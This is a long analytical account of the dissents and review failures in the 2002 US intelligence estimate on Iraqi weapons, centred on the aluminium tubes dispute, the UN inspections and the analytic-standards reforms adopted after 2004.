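It was reasonable for the CIA to ask why Iraq demanded such precisely made tubes. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded, as international inspectors had before it, that the tubes were for rockets, but it found that Iraq had also accepted poorer tubes for the same weapon. It attributed the inconsistency largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. The CIA's own explanation, that the tubes were for centrifuges, depended on a centrifuge design it could not identify. When the Energy Department's analysts asked at the September 2002 drafting meeting which design Iraq would use, the CIA's centrifuge analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate.

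### "Because we funded it"

The CIA also commissioned tests of whether the tubes could survive at centrifuge speeds. The estimate reported that one tube had reached 60,000 revolutions per minute. In January 2003 the CIA announced that tubes had "successfully spun to 90,000 rpm", about the operating speed of a Zippe centrifuge of that width. The CIA's report described five tests, four of which had failed or been stopped.

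The Energy Department's analysts asked questions, and in May 2003, after the invasion, the CIA issued a correction. In 31 tests, only one tube had reached 90,000 revolutions without apparent damage, and it had run for 65 minutes, not the two hours first reported.

Those analysts also thought the CIA had tested the wrong thing. Engineers normally spin a rotor until it breaks, because it needs a safety margin to run for years. The analysts wanted a rotor that would not break until about 20% above its working speed, or 108,000 revolutions per minute. The few tubes that the CIA had properly run to failure broke at between 96,000 and 100,100, a margin of 7 to 11%. Stress in a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed, so a 20% margin in speed allows for 44% more stress, while these tubes could take only about 14 to 24% more.

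The Senate committee asked the CIA's centrifuge analyst why he had not consulted the government's nuclear experts about the tests. "Because we funded it," he said. "It was our testing." He added that the CIA had been trying to prove things "that we wanted to prove". The agency had also kept the Energy Department out of a one-day study by CIA contractors in September 2002.

In January 2003 CIA analysts consulted the Pentagon's rocket engineers, who told them that the tubes were perfectly usable for rockets. One engineer had expected to be asked for an objective opinion but came to believe that the visiting analyst "had an agenda". Most of this testing and consulting came after the estimate, so it cannot explain what the agencies wrote in October, but it shows how little the written dissent changed the CIA's behaviour. The disagreement with the country's centrifuge specialists was a good reason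 to design the tests with them, but the CIA kept working without them.

### The Energy Department's concession

The Energy Department rejected the centrifuge theory but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In August 2001 its analysts wrote that they could not tell whether the rebuilding had begun. By July 2002 they thought the signs suggested it had, citing Iraq's efforts to buy magnets, Saddam Hussein's meetings with nuclear scientists and the reports about uranium from Niger.

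None of this was good evidence. The magnets were probably for missiles. The estimate claimed that many of the people at the planned magnet factory had worked on Iraq's old centrifuge programme, but the officer in charge of the nuclear section later admitted this was a mistake. They had worked on a different enrichment method, which used magnets. The estimate also claimed that nuclear scientists had recently moved back to Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission, but the CIA could not show this. One of Saddam's supposed exhortations about nuclear work came from a televised speech in which he praised engineers for their work on medicines.

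The aluminum tubes were the CIA's main reason to believe that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Anyone who rejected the tubes as evidence but kept the conclusion had to rely on the little evidence that remained. The Energy Department did this, and the Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations* called its stance "a flawed analytical position".

The department may have taken this position partly for political reasons. The Carnegie Endowment pointed to a passage in the Commission's report in which a senior intelligence officer said the position had "made sense politically but not substantively". An analyst said the department had not wanted to "come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding. These remarks cast some doubt on the Commission's conclusion that political pressure changed no judgments. But two remarks don't establish a motive, and the department's analysts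 had been moving toward this position before anyone requested the estimate. They also had the surprise of 1991 in mind.

Whatever its cause, the concession weakened the dissent. The key judgments reported the Energy Department's view in a parenthesis that first said it "agrees that reconstitution of the nuclear program is underway" and then mentioned its doubts about the tubes. A hurried reader would conclude that the experts were quibbling over one piece of evidence. *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, a New York Times investigation, found that when officials were asked about the tubes two years later, they pointed out that the agencies, including the Energy Department, had largely agreed that Saddam had revived his nuclear programme.

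### INR and the Air Force

INR disputed the conclusion itself. It accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to maintain the relevant capabilities. But it did not think the evidence amounted to "a compelling case" for an organised programme, and it would not predict a completion date for "activities it does not now see happening".

Refusing to give a date was sensible, because the majority's dates were confusing. The estimate said that the rebuilding began soon after December 1998 and that Iraq would then need five to seven years to make enough uranium for a weapon, yet it did not expect a weapon before 2007. The officer in charge told the Senate committee that the five to seven years ran from 2002, since Iraq had only been putting the pieces together before then, but a reader could hardly have guessed this from the estimate.

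INR was less wrong than the other agencies, but still partly wrong. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had made no attempt to rebuild its nuclear weapons program after 1991. INR had also done little to circulate its opinion. It gave the drafters an unfinished paper on the tubes but published nothing on them until 9 October, eight days after the board had approved the estimate. Until then, anyone following the dispute had to rely almost entirely on the Energy Department's technical notes for the case against the CIA.

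In its footnote on the drones, the Air Force argued that the new aircraft's small size suggested it was meant mainly for reconnaissance, but conceded that such a drone could carry biological agents. In its findings, the Commission sided with the Air Force, calling the majority's view "too much of an inferential leap" from very little hard evidence.

A single footnote gave readers a poor idea of how much disagreement there was. Kerr noted the Senate committee's finding that most analysts believed the drones were for conventional missions. An agency may let a sentence pass because it does not care enough to fight over it, but readers who see only one agency dissent naturally assume that all the others are convinced.

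### What "most agencies" meant

The estimate's case on the tubes began with the words "most agencies believe". The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) described the process as a contest for votes in which roughly ten agencies had one vote each. The agencies could not formally outvote Tenet, but they did take sides as if voting, and the CIA won the support of the DIA, the National Security Agency and several military intelligence agencies.

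The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the satellite imagery agency, which interprets pictures, both backed the CIA, but neither specialised in building centrifuges. The Energy Department did, and its officials told the Senate committee that the vast majority of scientists at its national laboratories rejected the CIA's analysis. The CIA's case had begun largely with the work of one analyst. The Commission acknowledged in general terms that the phrase may hide cases in which the dissenting agency knows more than the majority.

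The agencies in the majority had not all reached their views separately. The DIA adopted the CIA's theory in August 2001 after a presentation it found "very compelling", although the presentation gave the wrong thickness for Zippe's rotor. The Army's centre then gave its judgment on rockets without reading the opposing case, and the CIA cited that judgment as independent expert support.

A majority is weaker evidence when its members follow one another. Suppose five agencies each have a 60% chance of answering a technical question correctly (the figures are invented). If they work independently, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. If four of them follow the fifth, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, the same as one agency alone. A specialist who is right 80% of the time would be more reliable than either majority, but in an estimate that reports what "most agencies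 believe," the specialist's dissent would still appear as a minority view.

The layout of the estimate gave the majority a further advantage. The key judgments mentioned both dissents on the nuclear programme, and according to 911plus, a website that reproduces the passage, INR's box on the tubes came at the end of them. But the full technical argument was in an annex, and the summary of confidence levels referred readers to page 84 of 92 for INR's view. Someone who read only the front of the document learned that two agencies disagreed, but not that the tubes matched an Iraqi rocket to the millimetre.

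### How the dispute reached the top

The CIA told the Senate committee that its first paper on the tubes had been an item in the President's Daily Brief. Between July 2001 and July 2002 it produced at least nine more assessments, none of which added new technical support for its theory. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not read or answer them. The CIA explained that it had written them for the President, in answer to particular questions or on very narrow subjects. Those are ordinary reasons for restricting a paper, but the restriction meant that officials repeatedly heard one side of the argument.

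Tenet testified that he did not know of the dispute until mid-September 2002, although it had begun in April 2001 between the CIA and another agency he was supposed to lead. The New York Times reported on the dispute on 13 September 2002, so he may have learned of it at about the time it became public. The committee concluded that until then he could have given the President only the CIA's view.

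The White House also learned of the disagreement, but it is less clear when. According to the New York Times investigation, two senior officials said Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, knew of a debate before she discussed Iraq on CNN that September, but first heard of the rocket explanation soon afterwards. Another official said the President learned of the debate at about the same time. Other officials said they had told Rice's staff about the Energy Department's doubts almost a year earlier.

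The National Journal (2006) reported, based on records and unnamed sources, that Bush received a one-page summary of the estimate in early October 2002. The summary stated that the Energy Department and INR believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. If the report is accurate, the objections were prominent in what Bush received, so their placement cannot explain why they failed to sway the White House, although it may explain their effect on other readers. Administration officials later said they had relied on Tenet's repeated assurances that the tubes were for centrifuges.

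Later documents left out the dissents. In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN a declaration of its weapons programmes, and CIA analysts reviewed it in a paper titled "U.S. Analysis". They complained that Iraq had failed to explain the tubes or its efforts to get uranium from Niger. The paper mentioned neither INR's dissent nor the Energy Department's, and it went to the President before either agency could comment. An INR analyst protested by e-mail, and an Energy Department analyst replied to him that the government would eventually "look foolish" over "the tubes and Niger!" The CIA received the INR analyst's complaint on 23 December, but a set of talking points a week later left out the dissents again.

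INR had more success when it commented on a text before its release. It reviewed a draft of Powell's UN speech, and according to Kerr, Powell's team removed most of the material INR objected to. The speech still claimed that Iraqi officials were driving important files around in cars to hide them from inspectors, which INR had called "highly questionable". It also kept the claim about the aluminum tubes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* pointed out that Powell knew of the controversy within the government and that international inspectors had told him they disagreed with the CIA. So INR could get weak claims removed from a speech, but not one that the CIA's leadership was determined to defend.

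### Why nobody dissented on biological weapons

The biological section was as wrong as the nuclear one, but officials and analysts told the Senate committee that no agency had significantly dissented from it. The DIA analyst who helped write the paper behind part of the section had circulated his draft by e-mail three times. His colleagues' comments added detail but did not significantly change any overall assessment.

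The tubes were easier to argue about than Curveball's mobile plants. The American government had samples, the specifications were on paper, and Iraq had declared identical tubes to inspectors years before. An engineer could conclude that the CIA was wrong without knowing anything about its informants. The mobile plants existed only in Curveball's account, and the obvious way to challenge it was to question his reliability. INR's biological analyst wasn't told of some of the warnings about him, and so had little basis for a dissent.

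Missing information therefore explains part of the silence on biological weapons, but it doesn't explain why the CIA's own analysts stayed silent, since they had seen several of the warnings. The silence on chemical weapons looks much more like agreement. The Army's centre had a slightly lower figure for Iraq's stockpile, but the Commission concluded that the rushed drafting had not unfairly suppressed it.

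The agencies that objected had relevant knowledge of their own. The Energy Department had centrifuge engineers, the Air Force understood aircraft, and INR had political and commercial reasons to doubt that Niger would sell uranium. No agency had comparable knowledge of Iraq's mobile laboratories. Asking for more dissent would have helped little unless someone had also given the doubters facts.

The agencies could record uncertainty without a dissent. In December 2001 they judged the chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme to be between 40 and 60%, and in the same chart they rated the quality of their information as "poor". If they had rated the evidence for the mobile plants the same way, readers would have had a warning even though every agency agreed with the judgment.

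### Who read the full text

A dissent in an annex can influence only people who read it. All members of Congress could read the estimate, as could aides with security clearances, but the vote to authorise war came only ten days after its release. *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, published by FactCheck.org, states that few members read all 92 pages, which included the qualifications and dissents.

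The most detailed count comes from The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, a survey published during the campaign for the 2008 presidential nominations. Twenty-two senators said they had read the full estimate before the vote. The offices of 38 others said they had not or could not remember. The rest did not comment or did not reply.

Even 22 may be too high, because the senators were recalling something from years earlier, and by then it was embarrassing to have skipped the document. John Edwards, who sat on the intelligence committee, said during his presidential campaign that he had read it, then took this back. The Washington Post had reported in 2004 that only six senators had read it, citing logs that readers were supposed to sign, but a spokeswoman for the committee's chairman later told The Hill that no record of readers existed. A former senior intelligence staffer in Congress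 was sure the number was below ten but did not explain why.

Senators who read the estimate disagreed about what it showed. Bob Graham, who then chaired the intelligence committee, voted against the war and cited the dissents, mainly those of the State and Energy departments, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. Patrick Leahy said the findings were enough to make him vote no. But Pat Roberts read it and concluded that Iraq had the weapons, and Joseph Biden said he had read it before voting for the war. Russ Feingold saw a draft at a closed hearing, but said it was the briefings that left him unconvinced of an imminent threat.

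Graham's vote shows that the dissents could matter to a reader who took them seriously, but the other cases show that reading them was not enough. The readers were not typical senators, so a difference between their votes and those of non-readers can't be treated as the effect of reading. Many sat on the intelligence committee, and 14 of the 22 were Democrats. Senators who already doubted the case for war also had more reason to look for objections.

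A better test would track what each senator who was undecided in September 2002 read and how each of them voted. That would require a reliable log of who read the estimate and some record of the senators' earlier opinions, such as letters to constituents or staff notes. For the White House, the most useful documents would be the daily briefs on the tubes and any notes of what Tenet told President Bush when Bush received the one-page summary. If Tenet explained that the government's centrifuge engineers disagreed with the majority, then Bush knew about the disagreement and set it aside. If Tenet said only that most agencies agreed, Bush may never have heard about the engineers' dissent, which should have counted most.

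## Whether outside reviewers would have objected

The Energy Department and INR competed with the CIA, so a reader of the estimate could easily mistake their objections for rivalry. Experts from outside the agencies would have been harder to dismiss that way. But in its hurry the National Intelligence Council had skipped both the usual expert panel and the review by colleagues elsewhere in the agencies.

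It is hard to know how unusual this was. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that the final draft "usually" went to such a panel, but the Congressional Research Service (2006) wrote that outside experts took part in estimates only "occasionally". The committee also described the panel's members as experts from the intelligence community in one sentence and as outside experts in the next, so some may have been insiders.

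### The "amen chorus"

The Council's vice chairman told the committee that the lack of outside review had made little difference. Four national intelligence officers had worked on the estimate, which he considered a "virtual peer review". He also believed that nobody outside held a different view, so "all you could have called in is an amen chorus".

The four officers were poor substitutes for reviewers because they had assembled the text themselves. His claim about outside opinion is more interesting, because several people outside the agencies examined parts of the evidence before the war.

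The agencies could also have produced criticism when everyone agreed, by appointing a red team or a devil's advocate. A red team is a group assigned to attack a judgment to find its faults, and a devil's advocate argues the opposite case whether or not he believes it. The committee found that the agencies did neither. The managers who might have ordered either one shared the assumption that Iraq was armed.

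Colleagues can discount an assigned critic because they know he was told to disagree. But a red team on Iraq would at least have had to argue that Saddam Hussein had disarmed.

### A second opinion in one day

The CIA sought one technical opinion on the aluminium tubes while the estimate was being prepared. On 16 September 2002 it gave a stack of data and analysis to a team of contractors who already advised it on technical matters. The next day they delivered a paper concluding that the tubes suited centrifuges and seemed unsuitable for rockets, because the metal was so strong and the tolerances so tight.

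The contractors got all their material from the CIA. It included the Army centre's judgment that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, but the contractors did not discuss it with analysts from the centre or the Energy Department. "This was internal to the agency," one of them told the committee's staff. An Energy Department analyst had once given him a tutorial on 81 mm rockets, but he said it had meant little to him because the dispute had not yet come up.

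The narrow reading led the contractors into at least one avoidable mistake. Iraq had tested the tubes under high internal pressure. The contractors thought the pressure too high for a rocket motor, so they took the test as evidence for centrifuges. According to the Energy Department, nobody had given them the rocket data that would have shown otherwise. The test in fact pointed towards rockets, because manufacturers routinely test rocket cases this way and pressure testing is not a known method for centrifuge rotors.

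The contractors also accepted the Army centre's view that 60,000 tubes were too few for a rocket programme because Iraq could fire that many rockets in less than a week of war. The centre's analyst did not know that Iraq had held 160,000 such tubes in 1989 and still had many of them in 1996. Iraq made about 10,000 of these rockets a year, so 60,000 tubes would have been enough for six years of production.

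The committee refused to count the study as a challenge to the CIA's assumptions and called it an example of "collective rationalization". That seems a fair criticism of the CIA, which chose the reading list and the deadline, but a little harsh on the contractors, because people who see one side of a technical argument for one day will usually find it convincing.

The Pentagon rocket engineers whom the CIA consulted in January 2003 also had only part of the evidence, though they and the CIA's centrifuge analyst disagree about how much. The engineers remembered receiving the thickness of the tube wall, but the analyst said he had withheld it because they were not cleared to see it. Even so, they correctly told him that the tubes would work in rockets. They knew about rockets from their own work and did not depend on the CIA's account.

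One engineer said he had also noticed that the diameter was similar to that of an Italian rocket, and had advised the CIA to ask the foreign government concerned. He recalled the CIA's analysts saying this was not an option. The centrifuge analyst denied that the engineers had suggested it, and said he had already tried twice without learning anything about the rocket. In either case, the engineers had given their opinion to the people whose theory it contradicted, and had no way to take it further.

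### The inspectors at the rocket factory

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, eight weeks after the board had approved the estimate. Their findings came too late to change its text, but the agencies could have used them to revise their judgments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear matters. A separate UN commission, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

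Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 (*The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*) that his staff had studied satellite images and other information during the four years they were shut out of Iraq. American analysts had done much the same. But ElBaradei said that no such analysis could replace inspection on the ground, and that the IAEA had therefore reached no conclusion about what Iraq had done since December 1998. The American agencies, by contrast, had listed Iraq's continuing nuclear programme among their high-confidence judgments.

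By then ElBaradei's inspectors had made 139 visits to some 106 places, almost all without warning. They had entered every building that satellite images showed to be new or altered since 1998 and had found no banned nuclear work. They had also tested samples from rivers and surfaces for radioactive material. ElBaradei acknowledged that Iraq was not cooperating fully. Three Iraqis had refused to speak to inspectors in private, and he called this a restricting factor.

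The inspectors made the tubes a priority, mainly because the United States was so concerned about them. They took samples, visited the places where Iraq made and stored the rockets, and read the purchase contracts. In January ElBaradei reported only that the tubes appeared to be consistent with rockets and would need to be modified for use in centrifuges, and that the investigation was continuing.

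The IAEA later told the Senate committee that its inspectors had seen the factory making propellant and warheads, with 13,000 finished rockets in stock. Many of the old tubes had corroded outdoors, and the Iraqis expected to run out of good ones in 12 to 18 months. They said this was why they wanted new tubes and had asked for a protective coating. The Energy Department had argued before the war that such a coating made little sense in a centrifuge.

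The inspectors also learned why anyone would want such precise tubes for a cheap rocket, which was the CIA's best question. An Iraqi engineer explained that his ministry had demanded a better rocket without significant changes to the design. He already had all the other parts, so he tightened the tolerances of the tubes. Each change needed approval up to the minister. The IAEA checked the paperwork and found that every request to the ministry had a matching request to foreign suppliers.

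On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that his staff had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except copying a rocket. According to the United Nations record, he also reported no sign that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. In January he had said he lacked the information to settle the uranium question and had asked other governments for more. Kerr pointed out that the Senate committee later reached a conclusion about Iraq's magnets similar to ElBaradei's.

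### How the CIA answered

The CIA responded with papers that rejected the IAEA's conclusions. They gave few details of what the inspectors had found, suggested that Iraq was fooling them, and repeated that the tubes were for centrifuges. Most went only to senior policymakers. The Energy Department's analysts, who could have explained why the IAEA's findings were convincing, were again left out of the discussion.

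The agencies had some reason to worry about deception. From 1991 to 1995 Iraq denied to UN inspectors that it had ever had a biological weapons programme. But the inspectors themselves discredited that denial by showing that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria, than its civilian laboratories could use. Before 1998 the American agencies had relied heavily on inspectors for information about Iraqi weapons, but they became much less trusting when inspectors began to report finding nothing.

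The suspicion was also weaker for the tubes than for most other subjects. To deceive the IAEA, Iraq would have needed a working rocket factory, thousands of rockets and false ministry papers that matched its requests to foreign companies. CIA analysts could have asked the IAEA for the ministry papers and looked for mismatches, but the committee's account mentions no such attempt.

American analysts also discounted the inspectors' findings on biological weapons. The estimate had named the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute as a site for producing biological agents, partly because of increased activity there since at least 2000. Inspectors visited and found no evidence of weapons work. The analysts attributed this to Iraqi concealment and the inspectors' inexperience. But CIA and DIA analysts later told the committee that the activity could equally have been ordinary public health work.

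The visit to Amiriyah was weaker evidence than the investigation of the tubes. Inspectors found a complete alternative explanation for the tubes at the rocket factory, but at Amiriyah they found only no sign of weapons work, and a laboratory's staff can clean its equipment before inspectors arrive. Most of the work Blix's staff did had the same weakness. By the end of February they had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, according to a UN report carried by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Blix could not verify some of the claims about hidden weapons and had again asked for more information about suspect sites.

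Blix told the Council on 7 March that the remaining work would take "not years, nor weeks, but months" (PBS, 2003). The invasion began less than two weeks later. Blix wrote after the war that his instinct at the time had been that Iraq still had banned weapons. He began with much the same belief as the American analysts but reported to the Council only what his inspectors could demonstrate.

### Critics in public, and experts who agreed

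At least one outside expert did disagree, contrary to the vice chairman's claim. David Albright, a physicist who had inspected Iraqi sites for the IAEA, ran the Institute for Science and International Security. In September 2002, before the agencies had finished the estimate, he publicly questioned whether the tubes were specifically for centrifuges. He had no access to the agencies' files, but he knew centrifuges and had heard from government specialists who disagreed with the CIA.

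That autumn, Jonathan Landay and Warren Strobel of the Knight Ridder newspaper chain wrote that intelligence officers, diplomats and soldiers doubted the administration's case. The two reporters depended on what those officials would tell them and could not read the disputed reports. Knight Ridder owned no newspaper in Washington or New York, so relatively few of the people making the decision saw their work in the morning paper. Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector, went further and argued that inspectors had already eliminated 90 to 95% of Iraq's banned weapons.

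However, the vice chairman was largely right about chemical and biological weapons. Albright said after the invasion that he had accepted the government's claims about them. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, wrote in its own assessment, published on 9 September 2002, that Iraq had probably kept chemical and biological weapons from before 1991, but would need years and a great deal of foreign help to make its own material for a nuclear bomb. Most foreign intelligence services also believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

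A panel drawn at random from such experts would probably have objected to the claim about the tubes and endorsed much of the rest. It might still have used milder words than "Baghdad has", since people who know they are guessing tend to write "probably".

### Independence, access and a route

Useful reviewers need independence, meaning they choose their own questions and lose nothing by disagreeing. They need access to the evidence itself, since a summary may omit the fact that would change their minds. They also need a route to the decision-maker that the people under review cannot block. Each of the reviewers below lacked at least one of these.

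| Reviewer | Independence | Access to the evidence | Route to the American decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA contractors | Weak: the CIA hired them and chose their reading | One side's papers, for one day | Yes: the CIA drew on their work in the paper behind the estimate's section on the tubes |
| Pentagon rocket engineers | Yes | Some of the tubes' specifications | None: they answered only to the CIA's analysts |
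| The IAEA | Yes | Very good in Iraq, but dependent on governments for secret intelligence | Through the Security Council, while the CIA told senior officials it was being fooled |
| Blix's inspectors | Yes | Good at the sites they visited, but with too few leads and too little time | Through the Security Council |
| Albright | Yes | Technical knowledge and contacts, but no secret files | Only through the press |
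| Knight Ridder reporters | Yes | Second-hand, from officials | Only through the press |

Brian Jones, the British specialist, had expert knowledge and a clearance but was not allowed to read the one document that mattered, the MI6 report.

Reviewers who have access and influence but lack independence can also do harm, because a reviewer who already wants a particular answer is likely to find support for it in a large enough set of raw reports. The Carnegie Endowment noted that political appointees in the Defense Department had set up their own intelligence operation, reportedly because they disliked the professionals' cautious conclusions. These appointees were outside the intelligence agencies, and powerful officials read their work. Carnegie accepted that officials may have a valid need for a fresh look at the data, especially when a closed and secret group has produced it, but it regarded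 officials bypassing normal analysis as a warning sign for Congress and the public.

The missing panel would have had a better way to reach the estimate's readers than any other reviewer, because its views would have appeared in the estimate itself. Its independence would have depended on whom the Council invited. The Senate committee's description does not make clear whether panels normally saw the underlying reports or only the draft.

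### Three reviewers, one summary

Adding reviewers may achieve little unless they work independently and from different evidence. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a judgment contains a serious flaw and each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of finding it. Under those conditions, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so at least one of them will find it about 78% of the time.

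Now suppose all three reviewers rely on the same summary, so that anything that hides the flaw from one hides it from all. Together they will find it only 40% of the time, as often as one reviewer alone. If the summary leaves out the fact that exposes the flaw, even a hundred reviewers may miss it. The CIA's contractors and the Army's centre seemed to provide two independent expert opinions supporting the centrifuge explanation, but the contractors had read the centre's analysis.

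The benefit of good reviewers can be lost if their objections don't reach the decision-maker. If an objection has only an even chance of reaching him, the 78% falls to 39%, slightly worse than with a single reviewer whom he always hears. In its letter introducing the *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the Silberman-Robb commission made the reader partly responsible for drawing out objections, telling Bush that "no important intelligence assessment should be accepted without sharp questioning" about how the agencies had reached it and what else might be true.

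More reviewers also bring more false alarms. If each of the three independently objects to 10% of sound judgments, at least one will object to about 27% of them. A president who receives objections to about a quarter of sound papers may stop reading objections, so reviewers must explain their reasons well enough for others to check them, as the IAEA did with the ministry's paperwork.

### What a panel could have caught

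Anyone who compared one part of the draft with another could have seen several of the estimate's mistakes. The key judgments stated that Iraq "probably has developed genetically engineered" biological agents, while the main text said only that Iraqi laboratories were researching genetic engineering. The key judgments also gave even odds that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme, but left out the main text's admission that "credible evidence is limited". The officers responsible told the committee they had been short of space.

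An outside reviewer could have caught other mistakes with only a public document. The estimate claimed there was no evidence that Iraq had destroyed four spray tanks it had made from an aircraft's fuel tank. But the UN inspectors' final report, which went to the Security Council in 1999, recorded that inspectors had examined the remains of three of the tanks. A table of 21 biological agents that Iraq "has researched" also implied that all 21 were weapons projects, although the committee received no evidence that two of them were. A month later the CIA published a better table, which marked each agent as confirmed, probable or suspected.

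A competent reader could have found these errors in a few days, and some of the drafters wished someone had. A CIA nuclear analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the claim about Iraq "vigorously" seeking uranium should have carried a caveat, and that the drafters missed this partly because of the pace of the work. Such corrections would have made the estimate reflect its evidence more accurately, but would not have reversed its main conclusions.

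The tubes offered the best chance of a larger correction, since the rocket engineers and the IAEA both reached the right answer when they examined them. One rocket engineer on the panel, or Albright, could have added an outside objection to the Energy Department's. That would have made the dispute harder to treat as a quarrel between agencies, though nobody can know whether it would have persuaded Tenet or the President.

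The problem with Curveball's story would have been much harder to spot, because the draft gave no hint that nobody had checked it. An expert on biological weapons could have confirmed that a factory on a trailer was possible, and might have come away more convinced. Outsiders knew little even about the test that American contractors had run on his design. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* reported that Milton Leitenberg was still asking in 2006 what exactly the contractors had built and whether it had produced any biological agent. To find the weakness, a panel member would have had to ask who had met the informant and insist on an answer.

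The Council never named the people it would have invited, so we cannot tell from the record whether any of them would have objected. If the Council had chosen experts who shared the vice chairman's view, they would probably have approved the draft. The estimate would then have reported that outside experts agreed with it, and members of Congress would have had one more reason to believe it.

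## Safeguards added since 2004 and how well they work

After the Iraq inquiries, Congress and the agencies mostly chose to have insiders check one another rather than require outside review of every major estimate. Three directives now govern how American analysts weigh evidence, cite sources and get access to secrets, but none requires anyone outside the agencies to read a draft.

The Commission hadn't asked for that either. Its *List of Findings and Recommendations* proposed a non-profit research institute to widen contact with outsiders, but its other proposals were internal, namely offices for independent analysis and routine post-mortems on finished papers.

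### A Director without an agency

Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act* in December 2004, before the Commission had reported. The Act created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the intelligence agencies, a role previously held by the head of the CIA. The National Intelligence Council moved to the new Director's office, so the CIA no longer presided over debates in which it also took a side.

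The Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis* recorded an objection that separating the Director from the analysts might make the analysts' work harder to manage. Thomas Fingar, the first deputy director for analysis, doubted the premise of the 2004 intelligence reform law. In *IRTPA Transforming Analysis*, he wrote that it came partly from a story in which bad intelligence had caused bad policy.

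The Act also required the Director to ensure that agencies carried out red-team analysis where appropriate, and to appoint someone to review finished papers. The U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* bars this reviewer from helping to produce any paper. The reviews should check whether a paper describes its sources properly, separates evidence from assumption and includes alternative analyses "where appropriate". That qualification leaves agencies a good deal of discretion, and in 2002 managers saw no need for a red team on Iraq.

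An ombudsman hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the same official at first also ran the group that set the standards and monitored compliance. The rules now forbid the ombudsman from holding any other post in the Director's office. He can counsel, arbitrate and open inquiries, but he cannot withdraw a paper.

In January 2021, Barry Zulauf, then the ombudsman, reported to the Senate Intelligence Committee on analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that officials had altered or delayed work on Russia, and that some analysts had hesitated to describe China's actions as interference because they disliked the administration's policies. As an insider, he was able to criticise both officials and analysts, but his report came two months after the vote.

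### Words with numbers attached

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for finished analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended). The directive requires analysts who state a likelihood to choose from a fixed vocabulary.

| Term | Permitted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
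| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgment is. Analysts are not allowed to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Someone might estimate a 50% chance both that a fair coin will land heads and that a stranger is lying, with high confidence in the first estimate and little in the second.

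Analysts must also state any assumption that is the "linchpin" of an argument and explain what follows if it is wrong. They must tell readers when a judgment has changed and why, a rule that would have forced the 2002 drafters to explain the change from "could have" to "has". The directive also asks them to assess "plausible" alternatives, but this might not have helped with Iraq, because somebody would first have had to find it plausible that Saddam Hussein had disarmed.

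The vocabulary works only if readers know what the words mean. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the directive's terms. Without a guide, readers' interpretations fell within the official range 32% of the time. This rose to 66% when the numbers appeared in brackets beside the words. Putting the guide behind a link or a pop-up did not help much, and a table at the front of an estimate probably has the same weakness.

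Reviewers score intelligence reports against the directive. In *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, van Gelder (2019) questioned whether the rating scale was reliable, whether it measured quality, and how it allowed for expertise. Marcoci and colleagues tested its reliability in *Better Together* (2019), where fifteen trained raters applied criteria based on the directive to 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another, but group averages were reliable, and the researchers recommended at least three raters per report.

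Averaging raters' scores makes them more reliable because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between papers. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With an invented r of 0.4, three raters reach 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. The formula holds only if the raters err independently. The study also did not test whether papers with high scores turn out to be right.

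### Following a claim back to its source

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires numbered endnotes that identify each report behind a judgment. It also requires a description of anything that bears on a source's quality, such as his access, his motives and whether anyone has validated him. A reader can therefore look up a report and check whether the issuing agency has since withdrawn it, whereas in 2002 analysts had to remember that a fabrication notice existed.

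Endnotes alone would not have exposed the dependence on Curveball, because a hundred citations to a hundred reports look like plenty of evidence even if one man supplied them all. The directive therefore "strongly encourages", but does not require, analysts to write a source summary statement, which describes the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and identifies the most important ones.

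A deeper limit is that analysts must take their description of a secret source from the original report, so if the officers who deal with an informant leave out their doubts, the analyst will repeat the omission. The Commission wanted the CIA to standardise how all the agencies validate informants. According to the public text of its 2007 estimates, the Council had also begun requiring the heads of the collecting agencies to submit formal assessments of the sources behind critical judgments.

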